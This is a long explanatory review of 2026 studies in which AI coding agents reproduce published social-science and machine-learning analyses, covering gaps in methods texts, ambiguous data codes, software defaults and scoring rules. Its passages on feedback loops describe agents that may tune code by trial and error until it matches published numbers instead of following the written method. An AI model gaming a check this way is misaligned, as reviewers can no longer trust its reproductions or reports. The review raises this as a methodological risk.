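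The code was much weaker than the plans. Only seven of the 23 modules ran without modification. Three of the researchers reviewed the code together. The most common fault they found was a wrong data source, such as the wrong database table, in 15 modules. Thirteen modules left out steps of the method and 12 contained faulty logic. Seven contained guesses about details the paper did not specify. One paper required the analyst to know whether a file was a test, and GPT-4's code only checked for the word "test" in the file name.

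GPT-4 wrote this code without running it or seeing error messages. A current agent does both, so the low share of working modules is mostly of historical interest. The missing steps and guesses are more relevant today, because code that skips a filter can still run without errors. Liang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the papers' methods sections, which lacked the detail a programmer would need.

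### How accurately a model reads

Liang and colleagues' raters worked only from the paper, as GPT-4 did. In *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem*, Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the hypotheses, experiments and interpretations from 20 papers on artificial intelligence. They then asked each paper's first author, who knew what the researchers had actually done, to correct what it extracted.

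For 75% of the papers, the model captured every hypothesis and experiment at least partly. It did worse on details. The authors corrected the metrics for 15 of the 32 experiments (47%), the testing strategy for 31% and the statistics for 28%. The model also left things out of some papers with many parts. In one paper, it found seven of the nine hypotheses tested.

These error rates may overstate how often the model misread the papers, since an author can correct a detail that the paper never made clear. But the team had used two of the 20 papers to develop its instructions for the model, which would tend to make the results look better. The pattern is still a warning for anyone who writes code from such a plan, because the code needs the right metric, and a summary can get the metric wrong even when it describes the right experiment.

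### How much detail the plan needs

Kohler and colleagues divide the planning between two models. The model that extracts the methods is given the paper but not the data. It separates cleaning steps that apply to the whole study from those for a single table, and writes one specification for each distinct regression in a table. When it defines variables, it may include only details stated explicitly in the paper.

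These instructions do not require a list of what is missing. The agent that writes the code finds many of the gaps when it opens the data. It may then make "reasonable assumptions based on common practice in the field", which it should note briefly in code comments. An analyst therefore has to look through the scripts to find out which parts of a result depend on guesses.

The team's highly structured format may not be essential. In a test on ten papers, grades fell only slightly when two agents worked from a looser prose summary. The summary still named the variables and controls and included details from referenced appendices, but it described the regressions with phrases such as "columns 2 and 4 add controls" instead of specifying each column separately.

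The coefficients matched the published ones about as well as before. Grades fell by about a third of a step on a scale from A to F, which may reflect a small benefit from the structured version, but ten papers are too few to be sure.

The prose summary was quite detailed, and the labels in the blank tables supplied some of the structure it left out, so the result doesn't mean that a vague plan is enough. The test also changed the format and the level of detail together, so it can't separate their effects.

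### Finding what the text leaves out

An obvious remedy for unmarked gaps is to ask a model to look for them before anyone writes code. In *IdeaAMBIG*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for descriptions of machine-learning methods. Their benchmark has 660 descriptions, each with one known gap that would leave a programmer unsure how to implement the method. Of these gaps, 163 are real ones that had held up someone trying to use or reproduce the work and were resolved in a later discussion or report. The team created the other 497 by removing or altering a detail in a complete description.

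The best of 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, identified the known gap in 40.5% of the real cases when it only had to describe it, and in 16.0% when it also had to classify it. It scored 9.6% under the benchmark's strictest measure, which also requires the correct category labels.

When someone pointed out a gap, the model asked a usable question or named a suitable place to look for the answer in 80.6% of the real cases, compared with 13.6% when it had to find the gap itself.

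Each description has only one official gap, so a model that names a different but genuine one gets no credit. This probably makes the scores somewhat too low, but it is unlikely to explain most of the failures, because Ma and colleagues checked that the chosen gap was the main one in each description, and human readers found it more often than the models did. The models also received only text. If they had a data file too, they might find gaps like the two absence columns in the breakfast study, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

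A smaller experiment with 20 of the artificial cases shows how missing a gap affects the code. GPT-5.6-Sol turned each incomplete description into a fuller specification and then wrote code from that. Of the programs, 70% ran but only 30% implemented the missing detail as the original researchers had, so a program that runs is poor evidence that the plan behind it was right. When the team supplied the missing information, 95% ran and 90% implemented the detail correctly.

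Checking for known ambiguities may be easier than looking for any possible gap. Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, built a tool for particle physics that starts from a list of ambiguities known to cause trouble in that field. One is whether a rule for rejecting collisions applies to every particle jet detected or only to the jets that passed an earlier selection. The tool flags at most three risky phrases in the description of an analysis. For each phrase, it shows the user why the wording is ambiguous and gives two readings to choose from.

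In one of their examples, the description did not specify which jets a rejection rule applied to. One model applied the rule only to jets that met certain thresholds, another applied it to all jets, and both choices were consistent with the description.

Asking the user works well when they designed the analysis. Someone reproducing a published paper often has nobody to ask, so the plan would have to include both readings as alternatives. A similar list for regression studies could include how to handle missing values, the date for measuring age and how to treat people who change groups, all of which came up in the breakfast plan.

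### Plans that change in response to the published tables

Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, take a different approach to gaps. Their prototype tries an interpretation, compares the output with the published result and revises the code. They tested it on a well-known 1996 sociology paper by Bethany Bryson about which kinds of music Americans dislike, based on the 1993 General Social Survey. The prototype uses GPT-5.2 and works on one table or figure at a time:

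1. The model reads the paper and summarises the target table, including the outcome, variables, sample restrictions and treatment of missing values. It then reads the survey's codebook and matches each variable to a column in the data.
2. From these two documents, the column names and the first five rows of data, the model writes Python code, which the prototype runs.
3. The model compares the output with the published table and gives it a score from 0 to 100. If the score is below 95, it writes a report on the discrepancies and suggests corrections.
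4. The model revises the code, using the best attempt so far, the latest attempt and the reports or error messages from both. The loop ends when the score reaches 95 or after 100 attempts.

The two documents from the first step resemble the middle columns of the breakfast plan. They also revealed that information about one variable was missing. Bryson's regressions include an indicator for Hispanic respondents, but the paper does not explain how to construct it, and the plan noted that the list provided had no such variable. The code therefore used a makeshift definition. On the third attempt, this treated the indicator as missing for 93% of respondents, which reduced one regression from 756 people to 37.

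None of the three tables reached the target score in 100 attempts each, and their best scores were 74, 63 and 85. The paper's one figure reached 95 on the 24th attempt. Model fees totaled about $55.

Two of the researchers also reproduced the tables and figure by hand, which took them about 45 hours. The table below compares some of the results. Each standardised coefficient gives the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, for a change of one standard deviation in the variable.

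| Coefficient | Published | Prototype | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, all 18 genres, first model | −0.322 | −0.332 | −0.330 |
| Hispanic, all 18 genres, second model | −0.029 | 0.034 | −0.045 |
| Racism score, six genres associated with minorities | 0.130 | 0.132 | 0.021 |
| Racism score, other 12 genres | 0.080 | −0.002 | −0.134 |

The prototype recovered the central finding that people with higher racism scores were more likely to dislike genres associated with minorities, and that the score had no significant effect for the other genres. But its samples for these two regressions were about 100 people too small (549 instead of 644, and 507 instead of 605). Kubota and colleagues suspect that the code dropped people with missing answers more strictly than Bryson did. The prototype also left out the Hispanic indicator.

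The human pair missed the central finding, but the comparison was unequal because the prototype had access to the published numbers and could correct each table up to 99 times.

Those corrections also change what a match means. The report on the fourth attempt at the first table listed the correct sample sizes next to the ones the code had produced, and advised the model to code people outside a category as 0 instead of missing. That is sensible, and Bryson may well have done the same, but the loop would also have rewarded a wrong rule that happened to produce similar numbers.

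Kubota and colleagues acknowledge that a match can come from following the text or from trial and error that departs from it. They see value in both, because successful trial and error shows that the paper left something out. This is reasonable if someone checks which departures were necessary. The match alone shows only that some analysis of the data gives roughly the published result, not that the written method does. The two people working by hand also warned of "force-fitting" unclear variables until the numbers agreed.

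A failure after 100 attempts is in some ways more informative, because if the model cannot recover the sample size even when it has the answer, the paper may have omitted a step. But GPT-5.2 may also have missed something the paper does explain, and the score does not show which happened.

Code can be checked against the paper's text instead of its results. *ReproAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns a paper's requirements into a fixed "contract" before it generates any code, then audits the code against that contract. Hammad and Nojiri also work from the code back to the text. After the code is finished, one model reconstructs how it computes each quantity, and another compares this reconstruction with the original description to look for mismatches and hidden assumptions. In the breakfast study, such a check could reveal that the code counted only unauthorised absences, even if the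 coefficient was exactly −1.20.

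## Filling the gaps in samples, variables, estimators and software defaults

Code has to settle points that an analysis plan can leave open. When the breakfast script reaches the 126 pupils without a recorded income, it has to drop them, give them a value or handle them some other way, even if nobody has thought about which. A line of code or a program's default setting fills many of the gaps in a methods section like this, often with no note of the choice.

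Analysts make these decisions in a fairly regular order. They pick a data file, choose which rows to keep, handle the codes for missing answers, group the other codes into categories and set the units. They then choose the estimator (the procedure that turns the data into a coefficient), the method for computing standard errors, and how to round the results. An early choice affects every later step, while a late one may change only the last decimal or a significance star.

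### From the data file to the estimator

Replication packages often hold several versions of a dataset. The breakfast researcher might have deposited one file with every pupil, another without those who changed school, and a third left over from an earlier draft, all with the same column names, so the regression would run on any of them. Kohler and colleagues informally checked the coefficients furthest from the published ones and found that in some cases the agent had picked the wrong dataset from several similar ones.

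Even with the right data file, the analyst has to decide which rows to keep. The paragraph on the breakfast study gives no rule for a pupil who arrived in March, or for one whose record shows more absences than the year has school days. The analyst can check the number of remaining pupils against a published sample size, which helps, but two different exclusions can remove the same number of pupils.

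Codes for missing answers are more dangerous because they look like data. Surveys often record a refusal as a number, such as 99 or 999,996. Suppose the education authority had entered 999,996 for the 126 missing incomes instead of leaving them blank, and that the other 1,874 families had an average income of 30,000. An agent that overlooked the code would calculate an average of about 91,000. Its regression would include all 2,000 pupils, the number given in the methods section, so the sample size would look right. But the income variable would mostly separate families who answered from families who didn't, and the breakfast coefficient would hardly be adjusted for income. The opposite mistake is to treat real answers as missing, as Kubota and colleagues' prototype did with its makeshift Hispanic indicator.

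An LLM can match a category to the wrong code when the paper uses words and the data file uses numbers. One paper in Kohler and colleagues' sample refers to Democrats, but the party variable in the data has codes such as 100 and 200, and the paper doesn't explain which is which. Claude Code used 100 for Democrats, while GPT-5.4, running in OpenCode, correctly used 200. An analyst who knew the field might well have made the same mistake as Claude Code, because Voteview, a widely used database of votes in the US Congress, codes Democrats as 100 and Republicans as 200.

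Reproducing a second paper required choosing which survey answers indicated support for the Democrats. Claude Code chose the answers coded A1 and A2, while GPT-5.4 chose A4 and A5, as the original authors had. If the codes run from one party to the other, as they seem to, Claude Code reversed the variable, and its coefficient would have the wrong sign.

An agent can sometimes check such a guess without seeing the original code. If the file also contains legislators' names, the agent can look up one well-known Democrat to see which code stands for that party. If the survey also asked how people voted, their votes should generally match the party they are coded as supporting. Without such information in the data, the agent can only guess.

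Unit mismatches are less serious, but they can produce very large deviations. Most of those that Kohler and colleagues inspected came from scaling, for example where the published results were in dollars and the dataset was in cents. The breakfast table's income coefficient of −0.06 per thousand is equivalent to −0.00006 per single unit of currency. Rescaling a variable changes its coefficient and standard error by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A coefficient that is wrong by a factor of 100 but has the right p-value almost certainly has a unit problem.

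The choice of estimator matters more. One of the 48 papers examines why punishing corrupt officials is popular in China. Its authors used a specialised R routine for mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step, in this case ratings of morality and competence. According to Kohler and colleagues' automated comparison, none of the seven agent systems carried out that procedure, and they instead used simpler methods such as a difference between averages or a pair of ordinary regressions. One agent also put standard errors in cells where the original code had printed probabilities from a randomisation test, which compares the result with those from many random reshuffles of the treatment. The paper's omissions don't explain all of these differences, because the comparison found that Claude Code's method contradicted the description it had received.

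The last example involves a statistic that has several formulas. Suppose better-run schools are more likely to offer breakfasts and also have fewer absences. A researcher might look for an instrument, something that influences whether a school offers breakfasts but has no other connection with absence, such as the distance to a charity's food depot. An F-statistic shows how strongly the instrument predicts breakfasts, and a low value is a sign that the estimates are unreliable. The simplest version assumes that the errors are independent and equally spread, while the Kleibergen–Paap version relaxes those assumptions.

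One paper in the sample reported an F-statistic without naming its type. Claude Code and GPT-5.4 both computed genuine F-statistics, but of different types. Claude Code reported the one its Python library supplied, while GPT-5.4 rebuilt the Kleibergen–Paap version by hand. Kleibergen–Paap was the right type, because the original analysis used a Stata command that reports it.

| What the paper left out | Claude Code's choice | Table grade | GPT-5.4's choice in OpenCode | Table grade |
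|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for Democrats | 100 | C | 200 (correct) | B |
| Survey answers showing Democratic support | A1 and A2 | D | A4 and A5 (correct) | B |
| Type of F-statistic | Library's built-in version | D | Kleibergen–Paap (correct) | B |

Each grade covers a whole table, so this guess can't explain all of the difference between the two agents. Even when the guess was correct, the table never got an A.

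### Seventy-two coefficients and five levels of information

These examples show what a gap can do, but they don't show how much of a mismatch comes from missing information. One way to find out is to give agents more and more information about the same study. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, did this with a 2014 article by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan. (The project is separate from SocSci-Repro-Bench, although some of the same researchers worked on both.)

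Brady and Finnigan asked whether immigration undermines public support for social policy, and found no general effect. They combined country-level immigration figures with the 1996 and 2006 waves of the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries whether the government should be responsible for things like jobs, housing and health care. The test covers 72 country-level coefficients from two of the article's tables.

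Each of the 72 cells contains an odds ratio, a z-score and any stars marking the result's level of statistical significance. The odds ratio is the number by which the odds of supporting a policy are multiplied when the immigration measure rises by one unit, so 1 means no change. The z-score is the logarithm of the odds ratio divided by that logarithm's standard error.

The two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, had the data in every condition. In the condition with the least information, they had only the data and the research question. Further conditions added the methods text, then the published results, then the original Stata code. In the final condition, the agents had the complete package and could search the web.

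| What the agent had | Odds ratio exact: Claude Code | Odds ratio exact: Codex | Direction and stars correct: Claude Code | Direction and stars correct: Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | | | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| Also the methods text | 17.2% | 58.1% | 92.5% | 97.8% |
| Also the published results | 14.7% | 56.9% | Over 91% | Over 91% |
| Also the original code | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
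| Complete package and web access | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the code, the agents matched very few cells exactly (to three decimal places) on the odds ratio, z-score and stars together, except when Codex had the published results. Claude Code's exact matches averaged less than 1% of cells in all three conditions without the code. Codex averaged 1.1% with only the methods and 39.4% when it also had the published results.

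The study's supplement attributes the figures of 68.6% and 77.8% to "the methods section alone", but they can only belong to the condition in which agents had no description of the model, because the same passage gives a rate above 91% for every condition with one. The most relevant figures for re-implementation are those for agents with the methods text, which got the direction and stars right in 92.5% or 97.8% of cells, depending on the agent. The 1.1% for Codex is also loosely labelled and could belong to either of the first two conditions.

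So the methods text was enough for nearly all of the qualitative results and almost none of the complete cells. Part of this contrast comes from how strict the exact test is. In a cell with an odds ratio of 1.128 and a z-score of 2.458, the log odds ratio is about 0.1204, so its standard error is about 0.049. Any odds ratio between 1.1275 and 1.1285 prints as 1.128, and with the same standard error those values give z-scores from about 2.449 to 2.467. Two analyses can therefore match on the printed odds ratio but not on the z-score because of a difference too small to matter. A standard error that is 1% larger would also cause a mismatch, by lowering the z-score to 2.434.

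Claude Code's results fit this explanation. With the methods text, it matched 17.2% of the odds ratios but less than 1% of the complete cells. The z-score determines the stars, so nearly all the remaining cells with a matching odds ratio must have failed on the z-score. This explains only a minority of the mismatches, though, because more than 80% of Claude Code's odds ratios were also wrong at the third decimal place or earlier.

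The looser test may also be easier than it looks. Since Brady and Finnigan found no general effect, many of the 72 coefficients presumably have no significance stars. For those, the agent needs only the right direction and any insignificant p-value.

Surprisingly, both agents matched slightly fewer odds ratios when they saw the published results than when they had the methods text alone. Codex averaged 39.4% for complete cells, but its runs varied widely. Two were almost perfect, a third matched 72.2% of the odds ratios, and two matched almost nothing. That makes five runs, although the study's methods section gives ten per condition.

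Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that in the successful runs the agent found an equivalent of the original Stata routine and its rounding, while in the others it used a consistent but slightly different Python version. This is plausible, but in the successful runs the agent also had access to the published numbers, so it may have tried variants until one matched. Either way, the same agent produced different estimates from the same text.

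### What the article left out

Even the agents without code had more to work with than the article. In all of those conditions, the team supplied an instruction sheet with three kinds of detail that are missing from both the article and its online supplement:

- The column names for each variable in each survey wave, and the rules for turning numeric codes into categories. The same attitude question can be column v36 in the 1996 file and V25 in the 2006 file.
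- A key for matching countries, because the 1996 wave uses its own country numbers.
- The year of the immigration figures. The article pairs the 1996 survey with figures for 1995, and the 2006 survey with figures for 2005.

The sheet specifies many of the choices about categories and merging that an analyst would normally have to make. The 92.5% and 97.8% rates therefore apply to a methods text with a good data guide. An agent with the article alone would probably have done worse, particularly if it had used immigration figures from the wrong year.

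The agents still had gaps to fill. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the study by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, identifies four choices that appear in neither the article nor the supplement but are clear from the Stata code.

The first gap is how to treat 999,996, the income code for no answer in the 1996 survey. The second is how to code self-employment for people outside the labour force. A retired person has no current job, so an analyst can record them as not self-employed or treat the answer as missing. A regression drops anyone with a missing value, so treating the answer as missing could remove retired people from the sample.

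The third choice is how to fit the education codes, seven in one wave and six in the other, into the article's three levels. This is puzzling because the education codes are also in the same draft's list of details on the instruction sheet. Perhaps some of the codes were unclear on the sheet, but the draft contains no explanation.

The fourth is which country to leave out of the country indicators. A regression with a 0-or-1 variable for each country has to omit one as the point of comparison. Changing the omitted country normally changes only the coefficients for the other countries. It shouldn't affect the sample size or the immigration coefficients in the test, so it is unlikely to explain the mismatches.

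According to the draft, every guess the team observed was a defensible reading of the article. The guesses varied from run to run, and the sample size for a given outcome varied by up to about 1,000 respondents. Income and self-employment are the most likely reasons, because these variables directly determine which respondents have missing values.

Alizadeh and colleagues go further and attribute every persistent error to gaps in documentation rather than the agents' limits, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Codex matched more than three times as many odds ratios as Claude Code from the same methods text. The runs vary too much to rank the two agents confidently, but a gap in the article can't by itself explain why one run matches the published results and another doesn't. The runs must also differ, whether in skill, luck or a default choice that happens to match the original analysis.

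One mismatch was beyond any agent's control because the published table is wrong. The cell with the odds ratio of 1.128 has two stars, but its z-score of 2.458 warrants only one under the article's own key. An agent that computed everything correctly would print one star and fail the exact test. According to the draft, this happened in every reproduction, including those with the original code, which would make the highest possible score 71 cells out of 72, or 98.6%. That conflicts with the 100% the study reports for runs with code.

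### How a software default can remove a star

The breakfast paper states that the researcher clustered standard errors by school. The basic formula for clustering tends to understate the uncertainty when there are few schools, so an analyst may multiply the standard error by a correction factor:

factor = √[ G / (G − 1) × (N − 1) / (N − K) ]

G is the number of clusters, N the number of observations, and K the number of coefficients the regression estimates. Programs differ in whether they apply this factor automatically, and papers seldom mention it.

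In a smaller breakfast study with 12 schools, 600 pupils and 20 coefficients, the first part of the formula is 12/11, or 1.091, and the second is 599/580, or 1.033. Their product is 1.127, and its square root is 1.061, so the correction makes the standard error 6.1% larger. If the t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) is 2.05 before the correction, it is 2.05/1.061, or 1.93, afterwards. The usual large-sample threshold for significance at the 5% level is 1.96, so the result is no longer significant, although the coefficient hasn't changed.

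A second default affects the significance threshold. A program converts a t-statistic into a p-value by comparing it with the distribution of values that would occur by chance if there were no effect. Some programs use the normal distribution, which suits large samples. Others use a t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, where G is the number of clusters. This distribution has more extreme values when there are few clusters, so with 12 schools (11 degrees of freedom) the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.20.

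| Correction factor | Reference distribution | t-statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Normal | 2.05 | 0.040 |
| Yes | Normal | 1.93 | 0.053 |
| No | t, 11 degrees of freedom | 2.05 | 0.065 |
| Yes | t, 11 degrees of freedom | 1.93 | 0.080 |

All four rows are consistent with the statement that the researcher clustered standard errors by school. The p-value doubles from the first row to the last, and only the first row is significant at the 5% level. In this example, the choice of distribution affects the p-value more than the factor does.

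With more clusters, the difference shrinks. The original breakfast regression with controls has 40 schools, 1,874 pupils and five coefficients, counting the constant, so the factor is 1.014. A standard error of 0.400 becomes 0.406, which prints as 0.41 instead of 0.40. The result is still clearly significant under either distribution, but the reproduction would fail a test that required the printed standard error to match. Rounding can have the same effect even when the methods are identical, for example if one program rounds the coefficient before dividing and another divides first.

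Agents that write Python are likely to run into this problem often. In Kohler and colleagues' sample, the original code was mainly in Stata for 27 of the 48 papers and mainly in R for 13. The team found that agents reproduced the R papers more accurately than the Stata or MATLAB papers. Differences in defaults could contribute to that pattern, but so could differences between fields, since the R papers come mostly from political science journals and agents did better on political science in general.

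An agent can handle some of this by writing out the formula instead of relying on a library's default, as GPT-5.4 did for the F-statistic. But this requires knowing which formula the original program used. A sentence naming the program, version and command would usually be enough to identify it.

### Filling a gap by convention

The methods description didn't give the type of F-statistic, but GPT-5.4 could still make a good guess. Economists who allow for unequal or clustered errors often report the Kleibergen–Paap version, and large language models are trained on a great deal of economists' writing and code. A human economist would have relied on the same sort of background knowledge.

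Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, give a useful account of such knowledge. They are concerned with machine-learning papers, and they borrow three categories of tacit, or unstated, knowledge from Collins, who studied how scientists reproduce one another's work. They define each category by the extra material someone would need in order to recover it:

- Relational knowledge is what authors omit because they expect readers to know earlier work. The papers they cite, and the code for those papers, can supply it.
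- Somatic knowledge comes from practical experience. Someone can recover it by running the code and looking at errors, logs and results.
- Collective knowledge consists of a research community's habits, such as standard ways of preparing data. No single paper contains it, so someone has to infer it from many examples.

Regression studies have equivalents of all three. A paper may describe an index as "following" an earlier article, which contains the formula. An analyst who prints the largest incomes will see that 999,996 is a code. Researchers share a habit of using a particular F-statistic for a given kind of regression. A language model learns some of these shared habits in training, and a stronger model probably learns more.

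One complication with the somatic category is that, in Li and colleagues' own system, the feedback from running the code includes how far its performance is from the paper's result. The system can therefore work towards a published number by trial and error, as Kubota and colleagues' prototype can. Noticing an impossible income is safer feedback because it doesn't depend on the published result.

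Agents and researchers can also have different habits, which makes convention a less reliable guide. In another experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues asked the same two agents to design their own tests of the immigration hypothesis. With 20 runs per agent, 84% of Codex's models and 60% of Claude Code's were ordinary linear regressions, compared with 8% of the models from 20 human teams. Both agents controlled for a country's GDP per person in every model, while the human teams did so in 8% of theirs.

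The human teams had first reproduced Brady and Finnigan's analysis, which used a different kind of regression, and this may have kept their own methods closer to the original. Even so, the comparison suggests that an agent choosing its own method would often pick one that researchers on this question did not.

The two agents also disagreed with each other. Immigration can be measured as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (new arrivals). In its plans, Claude Code put both measures in the same main model to estimate the effect of one while holding the other constant. Codex put them in separate models because the effects of two measures that rise and fall together are hard to separate. An econometrics textbook could support either choice. If a paper stated only that it "examined immigrant stock and flow", each agent would confidently fill the gap in its own way, and they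 would get different coefficients.

This is why a correct guess doesn't show that the paper was clear. If the breakfast paper doesn't say that the researcher dropped pupils without a recorded income, a strong model may still drop them because most regression software does. The match then depends on the reader as well as the text. Kohler and colleagues attribute the largest share of discrepancies to the papers, but they note that stronger agents produced fewer of these discrepancies because they more often guessed what the original researchers had done. A count of mismatches therefore misses every gap that the agent filled correctly, and the same paper will look better documented as models improve.

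A seemingly good guess may also come from memory, if GPT-5.4's training data included the paper's code. When a paper departs from convention without reporting it, the knowledge of conventions that usually helps the agent will lead it to the wrong answer, as may have happened with the code for Democrats.

Repeating the analysis can expose some of these gaps. Kohler and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex each reproduce 20 papers three times. When two runs' estimates of the same coefficient were compared, they differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors in 25% to 32% of cases, depending on the agent. Some of that variation must come from mistakes, but when a coefficient varies this much between runs, it is worth checking whether the methods description leaves out a detail that affects it.

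Agreement between runs is harder to interpret because runs of the same language model tend to make the same choices. If ten runs all code Democrats as 100, they may all rest on one shared assumption. For pairs of statistical models, Alizadeh and colleagues calculated the proportion of choices made in either model that were made in both. The median was 0.70 for pairs of Codex's models and about 0.45 for pairs from the human teams.

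A more direct test is to change the assumption and see whether the estimate changes. An agent could run the breakfast regression once without the 126 pupils and once with average incomes filled in, and report both estimates, −1.20 and −1.27. Because they differ, the paper needed a sentence about missing incomes, even if the agent's first guess happened to give the published number.

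## Scoring a reproduction against the published numbers

A re-implementation rarely matches every published number, so researchers need a rule for how close a result has to be to count as a reproduction. Different rules measure different things. Suppose a paper reports a coefficient of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, and an agent working from the methods description gets 0.15 with the same standard error.

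| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match after rounding | 0.15 and 0.30 | Fail |
| Same sign | Both positive | Pass |
| Within 1.96 original standard errors | 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5 | Pass |
| Grade from A to F | 50% too small | D |
| Cohen's d within 0.05 or 0.20, about 40 people | 0.97 and 0.49 | Fail on both |
| Cohen's d within 0.05 or 0.20, about 10,000 people | 0.06 and 0.03 | Pass on both |
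| Significant at the 5% level | t falls from 3.0 to 1.5 | Significance lost |
| Rubric marked by a language model | Depends on the criteria | No fixed answer |

### Exact matches, signs and standard errors

A reproduced estimate is an exact match if it equals the published number when rounded to the same number of digits. Scoring by exact match rewards an agent for recovering the whole specification, including software defaults. The criterion is stricter when the paper reports more digits. Any estimate between 0.295 and 0.305 matches a published 0.30, but a published 0.300 requires an estimate between 0.2995 and 0.3005.

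Sign agreement only requires both coefficients to be positive or both negative, which can easily happen by chance. In Kohler and colleagues' sample, an agent that wrote a positive number in every cell would get 68% of the signs right. The agent systems they tested scored between 75% and 91%, so the weakest gained about a fifth of the 32 percentage points available above that baseline, and the strongest about seven-tenths. Guessing could score higher than 68%, because the agents knew what each row measured. For example, someone who has never seen the breakfast data could still guess that pupils from richer families miss fewer days.

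A more demanding measure divides the difference between the coefficients by the original standard error:

|reproduced coefficient − original coefficient| / original standard error ≤ 1.96

This amounts to checking whether the new coefficient falls inside the paper's 95% confidence interval. In the example, any coefficient from about 0.10 to 0.50 passes.

That is generous for a reproduction. Standard errors allow for variation between samples, but a reproduction uses the same sample, so a faithful one should match almost exactly. A gap of 1.5 standard errors means the specification was different or someone made a mistake. The measure is also weak when the original result was not significant. If the paper had reported 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10, the interval would include zero, and an agent that found no effect would pass.

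### Grades from A to F

Kohler and colleagues grade each cell on both the sign and the percentage difference. They use absolute differences instead when the published value is very close to zero, because percentages become unstable there.

| Grade | Points | Difference from the published value | Difference if the published value is within 0.001 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Under 2% | Under 0.002 |
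| B | 4 | 2% to under 20% | 0.002 to under 0.02 |
| C | 3 | 20% to under 40% | 0.02 to under 0.05 |
| D | 2 | 40% to under 60% | 0.05 to under 0.1 |
| E | 1 | 60% or more, or wrong sign | 0.1 or more, or wrong sign |
| F | 0 | No number | No number |

The grades work for any number in a table, including sample sizes, and a wildly wrong estimate counts the same as any other E. But the change of rule near zero produces odd results. A published 0.0008 reproduced as 0.0025 earns an A, although it is about three times the published value, while a published 0.0012 reproduced as 0.0016 earns a C.

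Before grading, the program may rescale a number that differs from the published one by roughly a power of ten. This keeps a reproduction from failing just because one table is in thousands and the other is in single units, but it could also hide a real tenfold error.

The bigger weakness is that percentage differences don't account for the precision of the published estimate. If a paper reports 0.30 with a standard error of 0.01 and the agent gets 0.25, the result earns a B despite being five standard errors away. If the paper reports 0.03 with a standard error of 0.10 and the agent gets 0.06, the result earns an E despite being less than a third of a standard error away.

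### Cohen's d and the size of the sample

Like Multi100, Holtdirk and colleagues convert test statistics to Cohen's d. For a t-statistic, the conversion goes through a correlation, r, and uses the degrees of freedom, df:

r = √[ t² / (t² + df) ]

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

Since 1 − r² equals df / (t² + df), the term t² + df cancels, and for a positive t the formula reduces to

d = 2t / √df

They count a result as recovered if its d is within 0.05 of the original, or within 0.20 under a broader rule. The last formula shows what this means for the t-statistic. A tolerance of 0.05 in d lets t move by 0.05 × √df / 2, which grows with the sample:

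| Degrees of freedom | Change in t allowed by 0.05 | Range around an original t of 3.0 | Change in t allowed by 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.15 | 2.85 to 3.15 | 0.6 |
| 9,998 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 5.5 | 10 |

The rule is strict in a study of 40 people and very loose in a study of 10,000. In the larger study, a reproduction with a t-statistic of 0.5 (p = 0.62) would count as recovering a result with a p-value of 0.003. This makes sense for someone who only wants to know how large the effect is, because d values of 0.06 and 0.01 are both tiny, but it makes much less sense as a check on whether the agent followed the paper's method.

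A fixed tolerance also favours small effects, since a tolerance of 0.05 is half of an effect of 0.10 but only a twentieth of an effect of 1.0. Holtdirk and colleagues found recovery rates of about 30% for original effects below 0.5 and about 15% for larger ones. They made this comparison to see whether large published effects might reflect opportunistic choices by the original researchers, but the scoring rule alone could produce such a gap.

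The conversion uses only the t-statistic and the degrees of freedom, so mismatched units don't affect it, but a real change in the coefficient may not change d either. If the agent in the first example had got 0.15 with a standard error of 0.05, its t-statistic would be 3.0, the same as the paper's. The coefficient would still be graded D, even though the agent's d matched the paper's exactly.

The degrees of freedom can cause even larger discrepancies in d, even when the regression is the same. The breakfast coefficient of −1.20 has a standard error of 0.40, so its t-statistic is 3.0 in absolute value. With 1,874 pupils and five estimated coefficients, an agent could report 1,869 degrees of freedom, which gives a d of 0.14. Software that clusters by school may instead report 39, one less than the number of schools, which gives 0.96. Dividing the coefficient by the standard deviation of days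 absent gave 0.20.

Holtdirk and colleagues' agents report their own test statistics and degrees of freedom, so errors of this kind can enter the scores. The team manually reviewed every run with an absolute d above 10, a threshold that a d of 0.96 would not have reached. They excluded all 20 runs they reviewed, out of 6,300 in total. In nine, the agent had labelled a rank test result as a z-score, which produced a d of about 40,000. In another nine, the conversion used one degree of freedom instead of the regression's residual degrees of freedom.

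The recorded sign of d can hide a difference in direction between the original and the reanalysis. The team records a reanalysis as negative only if the agent concludes that the effect is the opposite of the original, so a slightly negative estimate that the agent calls inconclusive counts as positive. If the original d is 0.06 and the agent gets −0.04 but calls it inconclusive, the team compares 0.06 with 0.04 and records a match.

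*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of whether language-model agents show classic psychological effects, describes a similar problem with tolerances. The researchers planned to use a single score for how well each result matched the human one, but dropped it because any tolerance wide enough to defend for five very different effects was too loose to distinguish between them.

### Missing cells and averages

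Agents leave some cells blank, and the scorer has to either count these as failures or exclude them. Suppose a table has 100 coefficients. One agent fills in 60 and gets the sign right on 54, and another fills in 90 and gets the sign right on 72. The first agent scores higher if blanks are excluded (90% to 80%), but the second scores higher if they count as failures (72% to 54%).

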